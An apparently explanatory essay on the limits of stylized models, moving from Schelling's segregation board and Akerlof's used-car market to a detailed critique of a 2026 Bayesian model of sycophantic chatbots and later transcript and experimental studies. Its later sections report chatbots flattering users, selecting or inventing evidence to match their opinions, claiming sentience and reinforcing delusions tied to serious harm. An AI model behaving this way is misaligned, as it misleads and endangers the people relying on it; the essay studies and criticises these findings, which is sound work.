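# What Stylized Formal Models in AI Safety Research Can and Cannot Establish

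## What a stylized model is and what kinds of conclusion it can support

A stylized model describes a situation mathematically, keeping one or two features and deliberately leaving out the rest. Economists and biologists have long argued from such models, and so do researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Their models include an ideal reasoner talking to a flattering chatbot, a theorem about computer programs applied to the containment of a superintelligence, proofs that many goals favour gaining power, a robot with an off switch, a machine whose objective omits something people value, laboratories racing to build a technology first, and a statistical account of why language models state falsehoods.

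Each of these models yields a conditional result, of the form "if these assumptions hold, then this follows". Journalists, advocates and sometimes the researchers then repeat the conclusion without the "if", as a claim about all AI systems or all people. The economist Paul Pfleiderer calls models that change roles in this way "chameleons". The assumptions are usually false if taken literally, and the people who make them know it. The models may still be useful, but they support some kinds of conclusion better than others.

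In philosophy of science, a model's target system is the part of the world that the model represents. An idealization is an assumption that the modeller knows is false of the target system but adopts anyway, to make the mathematics tractable or the point clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists frictionless planes, isolated systems and fully rational agents among the standard examples.

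### Schelling's checkerboard

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, asked how much of the racial separation in American cities could come from the choices of individual households, without anyone organizing it. He scattered 138 counters of two kinds, in about equal numbers, at random over a board of 208 squares. A counter is content if at least half of the counters on the eight squares around it are of its own kind. A discontented counter moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content. Each move changes the neighbourhoods of other counters and can make some of them discontented, so the moves continue until every counter is content.

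At the start, an average of 53 percent of neighbours were of the same kind for one group of counters and 46 percent for the other, and 43 counters had fewer like neighbours than they required. By the end of one run, the averages had risen to about 83 and 80 percent, although no counter required more than half its neighbours to be like it. Schelling found that changing the order of moves produced a very different pattern with much the same general character.

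The target system here is the American city. The model's idealizations are that there are only two kinds of household, all households of one kind have the same preferences, nobody pays rent, and nobody looks ahead. The conditional result is that a mild preference produces sharp separation on such a board, given these demands and this rule for moving. Schelling openly set aside organized exclusion, legal and illegal, and the economic sorting of rich from poor, and he did not claim that either was less powerful than the process on his board.

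### Belief, choice and equilibrium

Counters follow a fixed rule, but the agents in many models of AI risk form beliefs from evidence, choose the best action given those beliefs, and respond to other agents who are doing the same.

Bayes' rule governs the beliefs. Suppose a buyer thinks that a used car has a 20 percent chance of being faulty. A mechanic inspects it, and this mechanic raises the alarm for 90 percent of faulty cars and 10 percent of sound ones. Out of 100 such cars, 20 are faulty, and 18 of those bring an alarm; 80 are sound, and 8 of those bring one too. After an alarm, then, the chance of a fault is 18 in 26, or about 69 percent. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, the rule is

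P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H) is the starting belief and P(H | E) is the belief after seeing the evidence. An alarm from a second, independent mechanic with the same error rates takes the buyer to about 95 percent.

An ideal Bayesian is an imagined reasoner who always updates in exactly this way, given a starting belief and a model of how the evidence is produced. That model can be misspecified, meaning that it is wrong about how the evidence is produced. Suppose both mechanics want repair work and raise the alarm for every car. Their alarms then carry no information, so the right belief is still 20 percent, but the buyer has reached 95 percent with correct arithmetic.

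Expected utility connects beliefs to choices. It is the average value of an action's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a sound car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a faulty one $2,000, then a car with a 20 percent chance of a fault is worth 0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 2,000 = $8,400, and the buyer should accept a price of $7,000. At a 69 percent chance of a fault the same sum comes to about $4,460, and the buyer should walk away. (Dollars stand in here for whatever the agent cares about.)

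When the outcome also depends on what someone else does, modellers look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. For example, suppose two car dealers each decide whether to advertise. If neither does, each earns 10. If both do, each earns 7, because the campaigns cancel out and cost money. If only one does, that dealer earns 12 and the other earns 5. Advertising earns a dealer more whatever the rival does (12 rather than 10 if the rival doesn't advertise, 7 rather than 5 if it does), so the only equilibrium is that both advertise, although both would prefer that neither did. This conclusion depends on the numbers chosen. If a lone advertiser earned 9 instead of 12, neither dealer advertising would also be an equilibrium, and the game alone would not determine which of the two occurs.

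### What a model can deliver

The most secure conclusion a model can support is a theorem. George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market contains a short one. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden 2000) examines this model alongside Schelling's. Owners know the quality of their cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to change hands. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. At a price of $6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $3,000 on average to their owners and $4,500 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay $6,000. The same thing happens at any other price p, because the cars on offer are worth p/2 on average to their owners and 3p/4 to buyers. No cars are sold, although trade would take place if owners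 knew as little as buyers about the cars' quality.

Anyone who accepts a theorem's assumptions has to accept its conclusion. An impossibility result is a theorem that no method of a specified kind solves every case of a specified problem. A method of that kind could still solve nearly all the cases anyone will meet.

A possibility result establishes only that something can happen in at least one specified setting, so a single run of the checkerboard model is enough. According to American Scientist (2013), researchers had simulated dozens of variants of the model but proved rather little about it, and nobody had settled how the degree of segregation varies with intolerance or whether the process always comes to rest. The possibility result doesn't depend on the answer to either question.

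A possibility result can also serve as a counterexample. The checkerboard produces sharp segregation without deliberate policy or strong dislike, so it refutes the claim that sharp segregation must come from one or the other. Schelling made this point in a later book, where he wrote that very simple demonstrations can discredit propositions that begin "It stands to reason that". He added that such propositions might still be true. The checkerboard does not count against the narrower claim that policy and strong dislike caused segregation in Chicago.

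Models also suggest mechanisms. In Schelling's checkerboard model, each departure changes the mix of neighbours for those who stay, an effect researchers can look for in records of who moved where and when. Models can also indicate whether an outcome rises or falls when one quantity changes. In Akerlof's market, giving sellers an information advantage reduces trade. But as Sugden points out, the deduction establishes this only with everything else fixed at the model's own values: two types of trader, indifference to risk, and one scale of quality. Economists would like to conclude that the result holds whatever those other values are, but they can't deduce that from the model.

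### What it cannot deliver alone

Nothing on the checkerboard bears on how many cities have segregated in this way. A possibility result has no frequency attached to it.

The effect sizes in a stylized model are not estimates either. Taken literally, Akerlof's theorem implies that nobody ever buys a used car. Sugden reads it as an extreme picture of a tendency that, in real markets, lowers the quality of the cars on sale without stopping the trade. That reading is sensible, but it discards the size of the effect. The same caution applies to the checkerboard model's 80 percent figure, which depends on the size of the neighbourhood and the number of empty squares.

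A model also cannot establish that its mechanism operates in the target system. The online notebook *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the checkerboard extremely beautiful and profound, but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of American segregation as actually practised. These views are compatible. Settling the historical question takes evidence about lending, law, violence and household moves, which more runs of the model cannot provide.

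Much of the trouble in applying a model to the world comes from confusing claims about some cases, most cases and all cases. Schelling's runs support the claim that some starting arrangements become segregated. The claim that all of them do is false even inside his model. He noted that in a version where the counters are in a line and each has four neighbours on each side, strictly alternating the two kinds gives every counter exactly half like neighbours (leaving aside the ends), so none moves and the line stays mixed.

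"For most" is harder to define. With 35 counters of each kind in a line, one could list every possible order, weight them equally, and calculate what share ends in clusters. Schelling's trials with random digits suggest that the share is very large. But real streets are not drawn at random from that list, and a housing authority that mixes tenants on purpose may start close to one of the rare mixed arrangements that last. With continuous quantities, there may be no obvious way to assign equal weight. Among squares with sides between 0 and 2 metres, for example, half are larger than one square metre if the squares are spread evenly by side length, but three-quarters are if they are spread evenly by area, and both methods are valid. A claim about "most" cases has no definite meaning until someone states how to weight them, and it is informative about the world only if the weights resemble how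 often the cases actually occur.

### How false assumptions can teach anything

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) explains why modellers cannot simply replace unrealistic models with realistic ones. A faithful model of interacting species might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured quantities, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Even if someone solved the equations, the solution would be too complicated for a person to interpret. Levins concluded that modellers must give up some generality, realism or precision to get the other two.

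This is one of the main arguments for simple models, and a strong one. In practice, the alternative is often a verbal argument whose assumptions are left unstated. A reader can check Akerlof's steps, change one assumption and see whether the conclusion changes. Sugden adds that stripping a model to its simplest form is a good way to find out which assumptions its results depend on. Philosophers and economists disagree about how a false description can support a belief about something real.

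Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that economists should judge a theory by its predictions about the phenomena it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. He thought that important theories would often have wildly inaccurate assumptions. His standard works reasonably well where predictions can be checked regularly, as they can for the effect of a tax on prices, but it fits the models in this section badly. Sugden observes that neither Akerlof nor Schelling proposed an explicit hypothesis to test, and that both worked to persuade readers that their assumptions about people were believable, which would be wasted effort if only predictions counted. Friedman's standard helps even less with a model of something that has not happened yet, such as the arrival of a machine far more capable than people. There is no record of predictions to check, so the case for the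 model has to depend more on whether its assumptions are believable.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg separates idealizations by the reasons for making them. Galilean idealization is temporary. A physicist, for example, ignores friction because the equations are too hard, and expects to put it back later. Minimalist idealization keeps only the factors that make the difference, on the view that more detail would obscure the explanation. In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several incompatible models of one target because each is good for something different. The reason for an idealization determines what a critic may fairly ask for. If it is Galilean, the critic can ask the modeller to restore the friction and see whether the result survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports arguments by Robert Batterman and Collin Rice that this is sometimes impossible, because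 some distortions cannot be removed without dismantling the model. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, reply in effect that philosophers have demanded too much. Drawing on practice in physics, they argue that procedures that fall well short of completely removing an idealization can still justify an inference from the model to the world.

Sugden himself thinks we reason from model to world by induction, as we do from one city to another. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit expects to find it in Cleveland, on the assumption that similar forces are at work there. The checkerboard serves as another, imaginary city to reason from. The strength of the inference depends on how credible the imagined world is, in roughly the way a realistic novel is credible when its characters never lived but people like them could have. The model's assumptions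 have to fit with one another and with what is known about causes. Sugden admits that he cannot fully say what credibility consists in, and he later defended the idea against rival accounts in *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* (2009). The weakness seems to be that credibility depends partly on the reader. A credible story can be wrong, and readers have much less experience to help them judge a story about superintelligent machines than one about neighbours.

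Till Grüne-Yanoff, another philosopher of economics, argues more modestly that people can learn even from minimal models, which resemble nothing in the world, because such models can change how confident someone should be that something is necessary or impossible. On this account, how much people learn from the checkerboard depends on what they already believed. They learn a good deal if they were sure that segregation requires strong prejudice, and very little if they never believed it. Either way, they don't learn how segregation actually happened.

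Robustness is the degree to which a conclusion survives changes in the assumptions. Testing for it provides a partial check that does not depend on whether anyone finds the model's story convincing. Levins proposed treating one problem with several models that share a central assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models agree, the result probably does not come from the details of any one simplification. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." He used three models to conclude that uncertain environments favour species with broad niches: one with two distinct habitats, one with a continuous range of habitats, and one with explicit genetics.

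He also gave an example of a result that fails the check. In the standard equation for population growth,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

x is the population, r its intrinsic rate of growth and K the number the environment can support. When K varies over time, a higher r leads to a smaller average population, because r also speeds up the crash whenever x exceeds K. Now let predators remove a constant fraction p of the population by subtracting px from the right-hand side. With K held steady, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 lifts the population from 500 to 800. One extra term has reversed the direction of the effect.

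The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober, among other critics of Levins, replied that agreement among models proves little if all of them are false, since it may come from a shared mistake. Sugden has a related worry, that this kind of reasoning is only about models. He kept finding segregation when he tried the checkerboard with various settings, and he is fairly confident that triangles or hexagons would give the same result as squares, but none of this tests the model against the real world. Robustness checks are therefore better at exposing fragile results than at confirming robust ones, because a single reasonable variation can refute a general claim, while many successful variations still leave open whether the assumption they share is true of the target.

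### "If it holds even for an ideal agent"

Some arguments use the fact that an idealization is false to support their conclusion. The reasoning is that if even a perfect reasoner would suffer a certain outcome, real people will too, because they reason less well.

A result about an ideal agent sometimes also holds for a real one. If perfect play cannot save a chess position against the best attack, no human player can save it against the same attack, because every move open to the human is also open to the perfect player. The idealization only adds abilities that help avoid the loss, and the loss still occurs. In general, the argument works when idealizing the agent makes the result harder to obtain, and when this is true at every step between the real agent and the ideal one.

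According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ronald Laymon proposed that conclusions about an ideal case carry over to real cases if real systems behave more and more like the ideal as their properties approach it. The long-run behaviour of a pendulum doesn't meet this condition. A pendulum without friction swings forever, but one with even slight friction eventually stops. Someone who studied only the frictionless case would therefore be wrong about the long-run behaviour of every real pendulum.

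Less rational agents can also avoid a failure that perfectly rational agents produce. Akerlof's market collapses because its buyers reason well enough to work out that a given price attracts only the worse cars. Naive buyers would assume that the cars on offer are as good as cars in general. They would expect the cars to be worth $5,000 to their owners on average, and therefore $7,500 to themselves, and would pay up to that much. At $7,500, the owners of three-quarters of the cars would be willing to sell. The naive buyers would overpay, since the cars they get are worth only $5,625 to them on average, but the market would not collapse. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that trade will certainly break down among ordinary buyers because it does among perfectly rational ones.

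The buyer with the two dishonest mechanics is another case. Perfect updating moved that buyer from a correct estimate of 20 percent to a mistaken 95. A stubborn buyer who never listens to mechanics stays at 20 percent and is right, though for no good reason. A careless buyer who counts the same alarm twice ends up worse off than the ideal Bayesian after hearing from both mechanics. Ordinary people are stubborn about some things and careless about others, so showing that even an ideal Bayesian is misled does not show that all of them would be. A modeller who wants to use the argument has to weaken the agent in each of these ways and check which direction the result moves.

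## The Bayesian model of flattering chatbots and the claim that anyone can be driven to delusion

The "even for an ideal agent" argument reached a large public in early 2026 through a paper about chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why some people become certain of something outlandish after long conversations with a chatbot. It begins with Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, had documented almost 300 such cases, and press reports had linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths.

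The most commonly suspected cause of delusions among chatbot users is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and validate their opinions. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Many commentators had suggested a feedback loop in which a chatbot's agreement strengthens a user's suspicion, and the stronger suspicion draws more agreement. Chandra and colleagues modeled this loop to check whether it requires any faulty reasoning by the user.

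### One round of conversation

The user in the model is unsure about one yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. In every simulation the truth is that they are. A conversation consists of rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, picking it at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are safe, she voices that opinion 70 percent of the time and the opposite one otherwise.
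2. The bot privately collects a few pieces of evidence. Each piece is more likely to favour the truth than the falsehood, but it can favour either.
3. The bot reports one piece to the user.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, using her own picture of how the bot chooses what to report.

At step 3 the bot follows one of two strategies. Under the impartial strategy, it picks a piece of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. Under the flattering strategy, it reports whatever would most increase the user's belief in the opinion she has just voiced, true or not. The flattery rate, π, is the probability that the bot flatters in a given round. The bot has no access to the true answer and is not designed to push the user toward either one, so any spiral comes from repeating the exchange.

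In the simulations, the user starts out 50 percent sure of the falsehood. In each round, the bot chooses between two pieces of evidence, each of which favours the truth with probability 3/5. (If the falsehood were true instead, evidence pointing that same way would have probability 2/5.) Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever the user became at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood at any point. They chose these numbers arbitrarily, aiming for plausible values, and report that the pattern of results does not depend strongly on them.

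### Two kinds of user and two kinds of bot

A naive user believes that the bot is always impartial. An informed user knows that it may flatter her but not how often. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and in each round she revises her beliefs about π and about vaccines together. When it flatters, the fabricating bot can invent evidence, while the factual bot can only choose which true evidence to report. Chandra and colleagues meant the factual bot to represent a chatbot that cites real sources but still aims to please, and the informed user to represent the effect of a public awareness campaign.

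| | Fabricating bot | Factual bot |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive user** | The spiral rate climbs with π and reaches 50% at π = 1 | The rate climbs more slowly, but is above the impartial baseline from π = 0.1 |
| **Informed user** | The rate is above the baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5, then declines from 0.6 | The rate is above the baseline from π = 0.2, and higher than with the fabricating bot |

The two rows of the table are on very different scales. PPC Land, a marketing news site, pointed out that the chart axis runs to 0.6 for naive users but only to 0.015 for informed users. The much-quoted 50 percent rate therefore applies to a user who never suspects flattery talking to a bot that always flatters. For informed users, the rate is at most about 1.5 percent at any value of π.

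Chandra and colleagues also ran a bot that fabricates evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. Naive users spiralled with this bot too, but less often than with the flattering bot at every value of π above zero. So within the model, matching the evidence to the user's opinion causes more spiralling than false evidence alone. Heavy flattery is less effective on informed users than moderate flattery because they soon notice it and stop listening. The factual bot is harder to detect, probably because selected truths leave weaker statistical traces than fabricated evidence.

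### Working the numbers

Chandra and colleagues published simulations without the arithmetic behind them. Their settings are simple enough to work through by hand, and the figures below come from doing that, not from the paper.

A naive user treats every message as an honest report of one piece of evidence. A piece that favours the falsehood has probability 3/5 if the falsehood holds and 2/5 if it does not, so it multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5. A piece that favours the truth divides them by 1.5. She passes the threshold of 99 percent certainty, or odds of 99 to 1, once messages for the falsehood outnumber messages for the truth by 12, since 1.5^11 is about 86 and 1.5^12 is about 130. With an impartial bot, this happens by chance in about 0.7 percent of 100-round conversations.

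An always-flattering, fabricating bot confirms whatever opinion a user voices. Once she leans one way, she voices that opinion more often and receives more confirmation of it. By symmetry, half of the users who start at 50 percent end up certain of the falsehood and the other half end up certain of the truth. Chandra and colleagues attribute the outcome to the opinion a user happens to express first, which slightly overstates its effect. A user who starts by voicing the falsehood ends up certain of it only about 74 percent of the time, because she may still voice the opposite view in the next few rounds.

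The 50 percent figure also depends heavily on the user starting at even odds. If the naive user begins 77 percent sure of the truth, her chance of becoming certain of the false opinion falls below 3 percent. The bot still flatters her in every round and invents evidence freely, but she mostly voices the true opinion, so the bot mostly confirms that one. If she begins 90 percent sure, the chance is below one in a thousand. Chandra and colleagues mention that a higher starting belief in the truth lowers the rates, but they don't say by how much.

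This protection depends on an assumption about how people talk. The model's user voices each opinion with a probability equal to her confidence in it, whereas a real person with a 5 percent worry about a vaccine may ask about nothing else. If the model's user voiced that worry in every round, the same bot would raise her confidence in it from 5 percent to 99 percent in 19 messages. What people choose to bring up with a chatbot therefore matters at least as much as how well they reason.

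The factual bot has less room. When the user voices the falsehood, it can find a supporting piece of evidence unless both pieces favour the truth, which happens 3/5 × 3/5 = 36 percent of the time. So it supports her in 64 percent of such rounds. When she voices the truth, it has to report evidence for the falsehood only if both pieces favour the falsehood, which happens 16 percent of the time. If p is her belief in the falsehood and the bot always flatters, the chance that the next message favours the falsehood is

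0.64p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48p

This exceeds one half when p is above about 0.71. Below that point, a user tends to drift back towards the truth, and above it she tends to drift further away, even though everything she hears is true. A user who starts undecided passes that point once she has received three more messages favouring the falsehood than favouring the truth. About 15 percent of naive users who start undecided end up 99 percent sure of the falsehood.

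The fabricating bot also has a turning point. It is 50 percent when the bot always flatters and 60 percent at π = 0.5. It disappears below π = 1/6, because the impartial messages then outweigh the flattery however deluded the user already is. The extra spirals at π = 0.1 come from runs of bad luck that the occasional flattery prolongs.

### How far correct reasoning protects

The informed user's low rates are no accident of the settings. A theorem caps them, although Chandra and colleagues do not mention it.

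Since vaccines are safe, each message from a bot that the user knows is impartial multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 3/2 with probability 2/5, and by 2/3 with probability 3/5. The average multiplier is 2/5 × 3/2 + 3/5 × 2/3 = 1, so her odds behave like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts such a game with one dollar and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever holding 99 dollars. If the chance were higher, the average holding would exceed one dollar and the game would not be fair.

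The same holds when the bot flatters, so long as the user's picture of it is correct. She then weighs each message correctly, allowing for the chance that the bot picked or invented it to please her. If she starts from even odds, her chance of ever becoming 99 percent sure of the falsehood is at most 1/99, or about 1 percent. This cap applies to the average over the values of π that she considered possible at the start. At a particular π the rate can be somewhat higher, which fits with an axis that reaches 1.5 percent. The cap also depends on her starting odds. If she is already 90 percent sure of the falsehood, with odds of 9 to 1, the cap is 9/99, or 1 in 11.

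The naive user has no such cap, because she treats the bot's replies as honest evidence. If the bot always flatters and fabricates, her odds are multiplied on average by about 1.08 when she is 50 percent sure of the falsehood and 1.42 when she is 90 percent sure. Because she rules out flattery from the start, no amount of agreement can make her suspicious. She reasons correctly from a misspecified model, like the car buyer who trusted two dishonest mechanics.

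So the large effect in the paper comes from a wrong belief about the source. A user who reasons correctly and has a correct picture of the bot runs a risk of about 1 percent, only slightly more than the 0.7 percent that a naive user runs with an impartial bot. Chandra and colleagues are right that flattery raises the informed user's risk significantly above her own baseline. They liken this to "Bayesian persuasion", a result in economics where a prosecutor raises a judge's conviction rate although the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. But the phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" in the title covers both the naive and the informed user, whose risks differ by a factor of more than thirty at the extreme.

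The informed user is also a poor match for the cases that motivated the paper. According to Chandra and colleagues, both Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, eventually suspected their chatbots of flattery but kept spiralling. In the model, a user who detects heavy flattery discounts what she hears, and her belief stays near 50 percent. People who spiral despite suspecting flattery are probably doing something the model leaves out.

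### Is the ideal user an upper bound?

Chandra and colleagues write that their ideal Bayesians provide "a theoretical upper bound" on how well people can resist flattering chatbots. They argue that if even a perfect reasoner is vulnerable, nobody should be surprised that humans are too.

Taken literally, the claim that anyone can be driven to delusion is false, for the same reason that the stubborn car buyer did better than the ideal one. A person who ignores the chatbot stays at 50 percent and never spirals. Someone who half-listens, letting each message multiply the odds by 1.1 instead of 1.5, needs a surplus of 49 messages instead of 12 to reach false certainty, but also learns little from an honest bot. Someone who counts every message twice needs a surplus of only 6.

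The model's setting also exaggerates the danger in some ways and understates it in others. The user hears only from the bot. If a friend gave her one honest report for every message from a bot that always flatters and fabricates, the turning point would move from 50 to 60 percent. But the model's bot can offer only weak evidence, with odds of 1.5, whereas real chatbots can build long arguments and encourage people to withdraw from their friends.

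The model still shows that it is possible to spiral into delusion with a chatbot without reasoning badly, because misplaced trust is enough. This result is useful because many people assume that only careless or unwell users could talk themselves into a delusion this way. Chandra and colleagues go further when they advise against thinking of delusional spiraling as a symptom of lazy or irrational thinking. Supporting that advice would require evidence about the people who actually spiral.

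Chandra and colleagues defend the importance of small effects by quoting Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said, "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." This is a fair point about priorities, since a rare harm from a product with a billion users can hurt a great many people. But the 0.1 percent is not a measured rate, and the model cannot be used to estimate one. Multiplying the model's own rates by a billion naive users would imply that a perfectly impartial chatbot drives about seven million of them to false certainty. That figure is not credible, because it depends on an even starting belief and weak evidence, both of which Chandra and colleagues chose for convenience.

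### "MIT proved"

Popular accounts of the paper mostly dropped its conditions. Dominguez (2026), in an early April newsletter article titled *MIT Proved ChatGPT Is Designed to Make You Delusional*, said that a perfectly rational person ended up delusional "every time the model ran". In the paper, the rate of delusion never exceeds about half, even for the most gullible user and the most flattering bot. *Mirror, Mirror, On the Wall*, on the website HRExaminer, similarly changed the claim that rational users can drift into delusion to the claim that they "eventually drift".

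Others kept the "can" but presented the evidence as proof. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* describes the four conditions accurately, but cautions only in its last paragraph that the model is far removed from real-world conditions. *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a United Nations University blog post, says the paper "proved the mechanism theoretically". Chandra and colleagues ran simulations and reported how often spirals occurred, with error bars; they did not prove a theorem. Their results are enough to show that spirals can occur in the model, but "proof" suggests a certainty about actual chatbots that no simulation could provide.

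An article on Blockchain.News reported that a factual bot, which never lies but cherry-picks truths, "proved more dangerous than a hallucinating bot". The result holds only for informed users. The factual bot is much safer for naive users, but a developer who read only the article might conclude that reducing fabrication makes matters worse.

The claim about design has the least support. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, objected to a widely shared X thread by Nav Toor that presented the paper as mathematical proof that ChatGPT induces delusions. According to Blockchain.News' *AI Chatbots and Delusional Spirals* (2026), he argued that the work is a stylized model, not proof of design intent, and that the thread mixes complex mental health problems with weak evidence. The objection is correct, and the paper supports it. The flattering bot's only objective in the model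 is to validate the user, and Chandra and colleagues describe sycophancy as a by-product of training on human feedback. Stanford University (2026) reports that Jared Moore, who studies the transcripts of people who have spiralled, similarly sees less an "evil AI" in real systems than a badly calibrated social sense built into the models.

The OECD's database of AI incidents includes an entry titled *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026), which classifies studies from MIT and Stanford under AI use that "has directly led to" psychological harm. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and says it is not an official view.

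### What transcripts show

Establishing whether and how people spiral with chatbots requires other evidence. The most detailed comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of theirs. These cases are real and severe, but the researchers recruited people because they had come to harm, many of them through a support group, so the study can't be used to estimate how many users spiral.

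In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, much the same team (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model to the logs to estimate how much each delusional message raised the odds of later ones from either speaker, and how quickly the effect wore off. A version in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the data far better than one in which the chatbot only echoes the user. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, and its effect on them was weaker but lasted longer. This supports the feedback loop at the centre of the Chandra model.

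It also points to something missing from that model, the chatbot's influence on itself, which was the strongest influence in the logs. The chatbot's earlier delusional messages raised the log-odds of another by an average of 1.09, compared with 0.38 for the chatbot's influence on the user and 0.24 for the user's influence on the chatbot. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to stay consistent with what it had already written. The bot in the Chandra model has no memory of its earlier messages. It responds in each round only to the user's latest opinion, so it immediately supports any doubt the user voices. A real chatbot may keep endorsing the delusion, which would make recovery harder than in the model.

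Mehta and colleagues are careful about causation, because they can establish only that one kind of message tends to precede another, and something else may drive both. A language model classified the messages, and people checked only some of its labels. Human raters also agreed with one another only moderately about what counted as delusional. An experiment would provide better evidence, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to induce long delusional episodes. For the same reason, nobody is likely to test the Chandra model directly by putting people through a hundred rounds of flattery about something that matters to them.

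The chatbot also makes a difference. Ten of the 19 people had mostly used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) audited chatbots for this behaviour in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. Their raters saw GPT-4o reinforce delusions and claim consciousness, while its successor GPT-5 more often calmed the user down, though it sometimes validated a false belief before correcting it. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found similar differences when they simulated a delusional user. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, and Claude and a newer ChatGPT model did not. A claim about "AI chatbots" in general hides these differences, which correspond to different values of π in the model.

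Nobody has measured π, the chance that a chatbot will pick the most flattering evidence available. Chandra and colleagues take 50 to 70 percent as a rough value for leading models, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues. Those tests measured how models handle medical and mathematical questions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that the models in those tests behaved sycophantically in 58.2 percent of cases but switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 percent. Neither figure measures π. The review *Characterizing the spiral* notes that writers on AI and delusions use "sycophancy" for several things, including validating a belief, elaborating on it, gushing, and mirroring the user's emotions, but the Bayesian model covers only the choice of evidence.

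### What experiments show

Batista and Griffiths come closest to an experimental test of the mechanism. They analysed a related model in which the chatbot draws examples at the rates that the user's current hypothesis predicts, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample of the world. The average belief across many users does not change, so if belief in a hypothesis averages 20 percent at the start, it still averages 20 percent after any number of exchanges. Each user, however, grows more certain of something, and the group splits into people who are sure of different things and are no nearer the truth. Unlike the Chandra title, their statement of the result includes the condition: a rational user will be misled if she assumes that the AI samples from the true distribution when it does not.

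They then gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle in which they saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence, and received another example. Among those who received random examples, 29.5 percent found the rule. Among those who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9 percent did, about the same as the 8.4 percent among those whose chatbot the researchers had told to confirm every guess. On a 100-point scale, confidence rose 5 points with the ordinary chatbot and fell 57 points with random examples.

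A chatbot told to praise participants, but not told which examples to give, did no worse than the ordinary one. This suggests that the harm comes more from the selection of evidence, as both models assume, than from a warm tone. But the median participant spent about five minutes on an abstract puzzle with nothing at stake, and every example they saw was true. A 5-point rise in confidence about a number rule is also a much smaller change than coming to believe that the universe is fake.

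Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The study appeared in *Science* a month after the Chandra paper, and both Dominguez and the United Nations University blog presented it as confirmation. The study is good evidence that AI flattery is common and affects ordinary people. But Cheng and colleagues measured how people judged their own conduct after one conversation, not whether a false belief about the world grew over a hundred rounds.

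They also compared a more flattering AI with a less flattering one, which leaves open whether people would have done better with no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) addressed that question in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, and their result surprised most of their colleagues. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investment choices, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with a chatbot instructed to flatter more, and some with nobody. If flattery drives people to extremes, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart after talking to the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers beforehand, and 82 percent predicted this outcome.

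Instead the two groups moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. The chatbot did flatter users, giving 63 percent more arguments for their leaning than against it. But it also gave useful facts and some opposing arguments, and people became slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. More flattery weakened the effect without reversing it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, much as the informed user does in the Chandra model. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than people who used it less, which fits that explanation.

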